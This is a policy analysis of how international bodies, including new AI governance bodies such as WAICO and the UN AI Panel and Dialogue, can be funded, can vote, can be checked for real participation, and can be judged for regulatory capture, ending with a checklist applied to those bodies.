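Compulsory dues, which the UN calls assessed contributions, stop donors from choosing what to fund. WHO members agreed in 2022 to raise theirs in stages until they cover half of the core budget. But a large state can still withhold its dues. Under the UN Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote only when it owes at least two full years' payments, so a large state can leave a serious gap in the budget before then. A reserve worth one year's spending would protect a small body, though members would have to pay for it in advance.

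A cap on any one donor makes withdrawal less dangerous. The UN limits each state's share of its regular budget to 22 per cent. Applying that limit to WAICO would be expensive. If its members paid in proportion to their UN dues, China would owe about three-quarters of the total. Suppose that came to $75 million out of $100 million. With a 22 per cent cap, China's payment *x* must satisfy

x ≤ 0.22 × (25 + x),

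which allows it to pay about $7 million. The budget would fall from $100 million to $32 million. A strict cap therefore suits a body with several rich members, and WAICO has only one very large economy. No EU country has signed, although China has invited the European Commission to join, as Zerkalo.az reports. A new body could start with a cap of 50 per cent and lower it as others join.

Rotating chairs and seats among states keeps any one state from holding them indefinitely, but newcomers know less than the permanent staff and may defer to them. Kuziemko and Werker's results also show that countries receive more aid while they hold temporary seats. Banning new bilateral aid to members during their terms would hurt poor countries most, so requiring all such aid to be disclosed is a better rule.

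Recruiting staff across regions costs less than it seems to if the limits apply to senior posts and to people on loan from governments. Staff on loan are cheap because their governments pay them, but for the same reason they may not be independent. If loans were banned, a small AI body would have to pay market salaries to people who could earn several times as much at a company.

Secret ballots make votes harder to buy because the buyer can't check what it got. Suppose a state offers a delegation $1 million for its vote. In an open ballot, the delegation earns the money by voting as promised. In a secret one, the buyer can only promise to pay if the proposal passes. If the delegation has a 5 per cent chance of deciding the result, changing its vote is worth

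0.05 × $1 million = $50,000.

Secrecy protects against threats in the same way, and might have emboldened some delegations in the shipping vote. But citizens can't check how their government voted either, and a government can't be sure that its delegate followed instructions. That makes it easier to bribe the delegate personally. In 2010, 22 officials of FIFA, the governing body of world football, chose Russia and Qatar as World Cup hosts by secret ballot. American prosecutors later alleged that several of the officials had taken bribes. For the 2026 tournament, FIFA let all its member associations vote and published each one's choice.

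Japan, the country most often accused of buying votes on whaling, repeatedly asked the Whaling Commission for secret ballots. It argued, reasonably, that small countries feared boycotts by environmental groups. Opponents, also reasonably, wanted voters at home to see what their governments were doing, and they narrowly defeated the idea in 2006.

The best compromise is probably to use secret ballots for elections and open votes for policy decisions. A delegate who votes against a powerful state's candidate needs protection from that state, and the public loses little by not knowing how each delegate voted. When a body decides whether to pause an AI model or approve a risky experiment, people have a much stronger claim to know how their government voted, even though openness also helps anyone who wants to buy votes.

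## Checking whether participation is real and whether a body is captured

An open vote shows which side each government took, but not who shaped the proposal or why it won. An outsider needs other evidence to tell whether a body listens to its weaker members or serves a narrow group. Organisers usually offer attendance figures, which are easy to collect but show little about influence.

### A partnership open to almost everyone

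The Global Partnership for Effective Development Cooperation grew out of a 2011 conference in Busan, South Korea, on making aid work better. It has endorsements from 161 countries and 56 international organisations. Charities, trade unions, companies and parliaments sit on its steering committee alongside governments. One co-chair comes from the donor countries, one from the recipients and one from the countries that both give and receive aid. Its second major meeting, in Nairobi in 2016, drew 4,600 delegates. That was about three times as many as the first, mainly because so many local people came.

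Two researchers who had worked in the partnership's secretariat studied it from 2013 to 2022. They observed meetings, read budgets and other documents, and held 97 interviews, including 18 with donor countries, 18 with recipients, 10 with civil society groups and 7 with businesses. To find out whether formal inclusion had led to effective participation, they examined whether participants accepted one another as legitimate, thought the partnership worth their time, could gain influence informally, and had the staff and money to take part.

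Interviewees from very different groups praised the formal rules, but the researchers found that practice fell well short of them:

- China, India and Brazil, whose participation had been one of the partnership's main aims, refused to join. Donors then lost interest and sent more junior officials.
- Recipient countries sent ministers and even presidents to meetings. But one of their representatives said they were often passive because problems at home overwhelmed them, and a handful of donors paid for the partnership's work.
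- One civil society representative complained that groups like hers or his were "consulted to death" while governments and donors made the decisions. It took these groups nearly seven years to win a fourth co-chair, who has no executive role.
- The business seat on the committee always went to someone from an organisation based in the North.

The researchers blame unequal resources and the indifference of powerful states, and giving countries a seat on a committee can't fix either problem. They were surprised that the states with the most capacity weakened the partnership most, by staying away. A forum on AI risk would have the same problem if the United States and China lost interest in it.

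These findings cover one body and rely on what selected people said about it. Former staff know things that outsiders don't, but they may also have loyalties and grudges. The study doesn't show how many decisions would have been different with more equal resources. Recipients did find some use for the partnership, since participation in its monitoring rose from 46 countries in 2016 to 86 in 2018.

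### Five measures of participation

People at roundtables for Chatham House's *Reflections on building more inclusive global governance* (2021) often distinguished having a seat in discussions from having a part in making policy. The table lists five ways to measure how far a participant has moved from the first to the second, ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Measure | How to collect it | How to game it |
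|---|---|---|
| Presence | Check the registration list against who came, and note each person's rank and employer | Fill the hall with local guests |
| Speaking time | Time the speeches from recordings or transcripts, separately for each kind of meeting | Give small states long slots where nobody decides anything |
| Authorship | Record who wrote the first draft and who made each revision | List co-authors who wrote very little |
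| Proposals adopted | Compare every written proposal with the final text | Submit many proposals that nobody opposes |
| Change in the decision | Record what each side wanted beforehand, compare the drafts with the result, and interview the negotiators | Start with an extreme draft and then "concede" |

Even attendance can be hard to check. Around 40 states joined workshops under China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but Natorski notes that the full list was not officially disclosed. Speaking time is easier to check when transcripts exist, as they do for some UN meetings on AI. But transcripts leave out informal conversations, and a civil society delegate to the Global Partnership thought that coffee breaks were where it mattered to talk to people.

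Judging a group's influence by its adopted proposals requires comparing those that had a powerful backer with those that did not. Suppose a group of small states makes 20 proposals and 10 reach the final text, a success rate of 50 per cent. If a great power backed 8 of the 20, and all 8 succeeded, then the small states won only 2 of the other 12, or about 17 per cent. The final wording matters too, because a drafter can weaken a proposal by changing "must" to "may" while keeping the rest of its language.

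A change in the decision is the best evidence of influence, but identifying one requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Looking only for changes also underrates the most powerful participants. If the drafters know what the United States will refuse, they may leave it out before the talks begin, and the American delegation will then appear to have changed nothing. Researchers should therefore ask drafters what they left out and why.

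### Counting signatures

Country rankings often measure participation by signatures. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, reports that only 6 of 40 countries had signed all five key international declarations on AI safety, and presents this as evidence of a severe lack of participation.

The figure comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025). Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher, signed the index's foreword and co-led the report that cites it, so the report does not independently confirm the figure. The index's country table shows that the five "declarations" are two texts from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, two texts on military AI, and the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. The six countries with a full score are the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Singapore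 and South Korea.

The result depends heavily on what one counts:

| What a country must have done | Countries that qualify, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Signed all four texts and attended the meeting | 6 |
| Signed all four texts | 8 |
| Signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts | 20 |

An index of participation also depends on which summits it counts. China signed at Bletchley and Paris but not in Seoul (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), while the United States and Britain signed in Seoul but not in Paris. An index that counted only Bletchley and Paris would make China look more engaged than either country.

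The sample also has a gap in its coverage of Africa. South Africa is the only African country among the 40, and it signed none of the four texts. Kenya isn't included, though it signed the Bletchley declaration and was a founding member of the network of institutes.

A signature shows that a government accepted a text, or at least didn't mind being associated with it, but the government may have had no part in writing it. A government can also participate fully in negotiating a text and then refuse to sign it, as India did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signatures are therefore weaker evidence of influence than authorship is, and more governments will sign a text that requires nothing of them.

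People who repeat a membership figure can easily mistake it for a measure of engagement. World Internet Conference cites a UN count of 118 member states that had joined none of seven major AI initiatives (Chesterman's round figure was a hundred). A speaker at a United Nations meeting later described 118 countries as not "meaningfully engaged" in the main discussions of AI governance. That may well be true of most of them, but a list of memberships can't show it, or show that the other 75 are meaningfully engaged.

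Two newer indices are more useful than a count of signatures for judging what a government does, though neither shows whether other governments listen to it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries, 13 of them high-income. It found that 14 had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, but only 7 had them for warning other countries about risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and only 6 had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries and examines the quality and implementation of their policies, as well as the role of civil society.

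### What it takes to prove capture

Accusations of capture need even more care, because people often make them about any decision they dislike. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that an industry consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own intent and action. They say that other interests, such as trade unions, could do the same. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to do three things:

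1. Say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to show that the claim is wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from this and towards the group's interest.
3. Show that the group meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The dismissal of José Bustani as head of the chemical weapons organisation in 2002 is an example of such evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the head of the organisation to take instructions from any government, which provides a standard for the public interest. Members removed Bustani after the United States sought his departure and openly threatened to stop paying its share of the budget. That threat makes the third step unusually easy, since few governments make such threats in public. But some members may have had their own reasons, and one dismissal isn't a repeated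 pattern, so by this definition it would not prove that the United States had captured the organisation.

Evidence of motive is much more common than evidence of effect. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who would soon be US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to get the railway regulator abolished, because it would increasingly take the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, contains only a prediction.

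A favourable outcome proves nothing by itself, because a policy can serve an industry and the public at once. The Montreal Protocol, for example, protected the ozone layer even though some chemical companies expected to profit from it. Some arithmetic shows how little one such outcome reveals. Suppose that 10 of 100 international bodies are captured. The captured ones decide in an industry's favour 90 per cent of the time, and the others 40 per cent of the time, because the industry sometimes has the better argument. If every body makes one decision, the industry wins in 9 captured bodies and 36 honest ones. The chance that a body which favoured the industry is captured is then

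9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 20 per cent.

Five favourable decisions in a row would raise this to more than 85 per cent if each decision were independent. But decisions are seldom independent, since all five may rest on the same good argument.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases. They think the American airline regulator, one of Stigler's examples, comes closest to meeting it, but they find gaps in the proof even there. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, considers the standard exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case could meet it without controversy.

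Much of the difficulty is in the first step, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could define it by the purpose of the laws a legislature has passed. An international body's founding treaty could be used in the same way, but if a few powerful states wrote the treaty to suit themselves, a body that obeyed it would not look captured.

The third step of Carpenter and Moss's test creates a different problem for existential risk. A funder or a school of experts may push a policy because it sincerely believes the policy will save everyone. If the belief is wrong, the public suffers much as it would from a bribe. Such a case would fail the test because nobody knowingly acted against the public, but it can still be capture in the broader sense that matters when a few like-minded people dominate a field.

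The amount of evidence required should depend on the response. Some legal scholars would presume capture whenever a regulator consistently adopts what the regulated companies propose. That pattern is too weak a basis for dismissing officials, but it justifies publishing records of their meetings or ordering an outside review, which do little harm if the suspicion proves wrong.

Abolishing a body requires much more. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely different one. Suppose a safety body could cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 40 per cent, but lobbying has weakened it so that it cuts the risk by only 10 per cent. Closing the body would lose that reduction too.

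### A checklist

The checklist pairs eight questions with the answers that should prompt a closer look, even without proof of capture.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| 1. Who comes? | The people most at risk are missing, or powerful states send junior staff |
| 2. Who speaks? | Time runs out before the small delegations' turn |
| 3. Who writes the first draft? | The same state, company or funder does so every time |
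| 4. What happens to proposals? | Nobody can trace them or find out why they failed |
| 5. Has a weaker participant ever changed a decision? | After several years, nobody can name an example |
| 6. Who pays? | The body could not survive the loss of one payer |
| 7. Do people judge matters in which they have a stake? | Their interests are secret, or they take part in the final judgement |
| 8. Who keeps winning, and did they work for it? | One group repeatedly gains at the expense of the body's mandate, after private contact with its officials |

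The next table applies these questions to three new AI bodies. "Unclear" means that the available evidence doesn't provide an answer.

| | UN AI Panel | UN AI Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who comes? | Experts from 37 countries, most of whom work in the North | 163 delegations, with at least 30 states absent | 38 signatories, none from the EU |
| 2. Who speaks? | Unclear | Too little time for every delegation | Unclear |
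| 3. First draft | The experts, but who writes which part is unclear | The two co-chairs | Unclear |
| 4. Proposals | Unclear how the experts settle disagreements | 1,532 submissions, whose effect is unclear | Unclear |
| 5. Changed decisions | Unclear, as it only advises | None to change, as it only discusses | Too early |
| 6. Who pays? | Unclear | Four donors for travel; otherwise unclear | Members' dues and approved gifts; China's share is unclear |
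| 7. Personal stakes | Members disclose interests, but the UN need not publish them | Unclear how far companies influenced the summary | The host country is also the likeliest supplier of AI services |
| 8. Repeated winners | No clear pattern | Too early, after one meeting | Too early |

None of this comes close to proving capture. Some of the Panel's members are company employees, but it has also warned that AI may lead to catastrophe, which an industry in control of the Panel would be unlikely to want. The Panel's most obvious weakness is that its members' disclosures of their interests are secret, which the UN could fix by publishing them.

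The Dialogue's summary left out biological weapons and loss of control, which probably suited AI companies. But many governments had asked for help with their own capacity first, which could explain the omission without any hidden lobbying. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that a company or government had worked to keep those subjects out. Earlier drafts would be a good place to look for it, if the co-chairs released them.

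WAICO's choice of suppliers will be better evidence of whether it is captured than the equal votes in its founding agreement. If its matching service recommends Chinese models that fail safety tests over safer ones from elsewhere, and Chinese officials pressed for this, that will be strong evidence of capture. Recommending many Chinese models would not be enough to show it, since they may just be the cheapest.

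Some of the missing evidence could become available within a year. When the Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, anyone can check whether the organisers give two weeks' notice of changes to panels, as the civil society coalitions asked. WAICO's members still have to write its rules of procedure, and an observer who obtained the first draft could see whether a small member had changed anything China wanted. The General Assembly will review the Panel's terms of reference in the same year. If a state tried to narrow them after an unwelcome report, that would be unusually direct evidence of intent.
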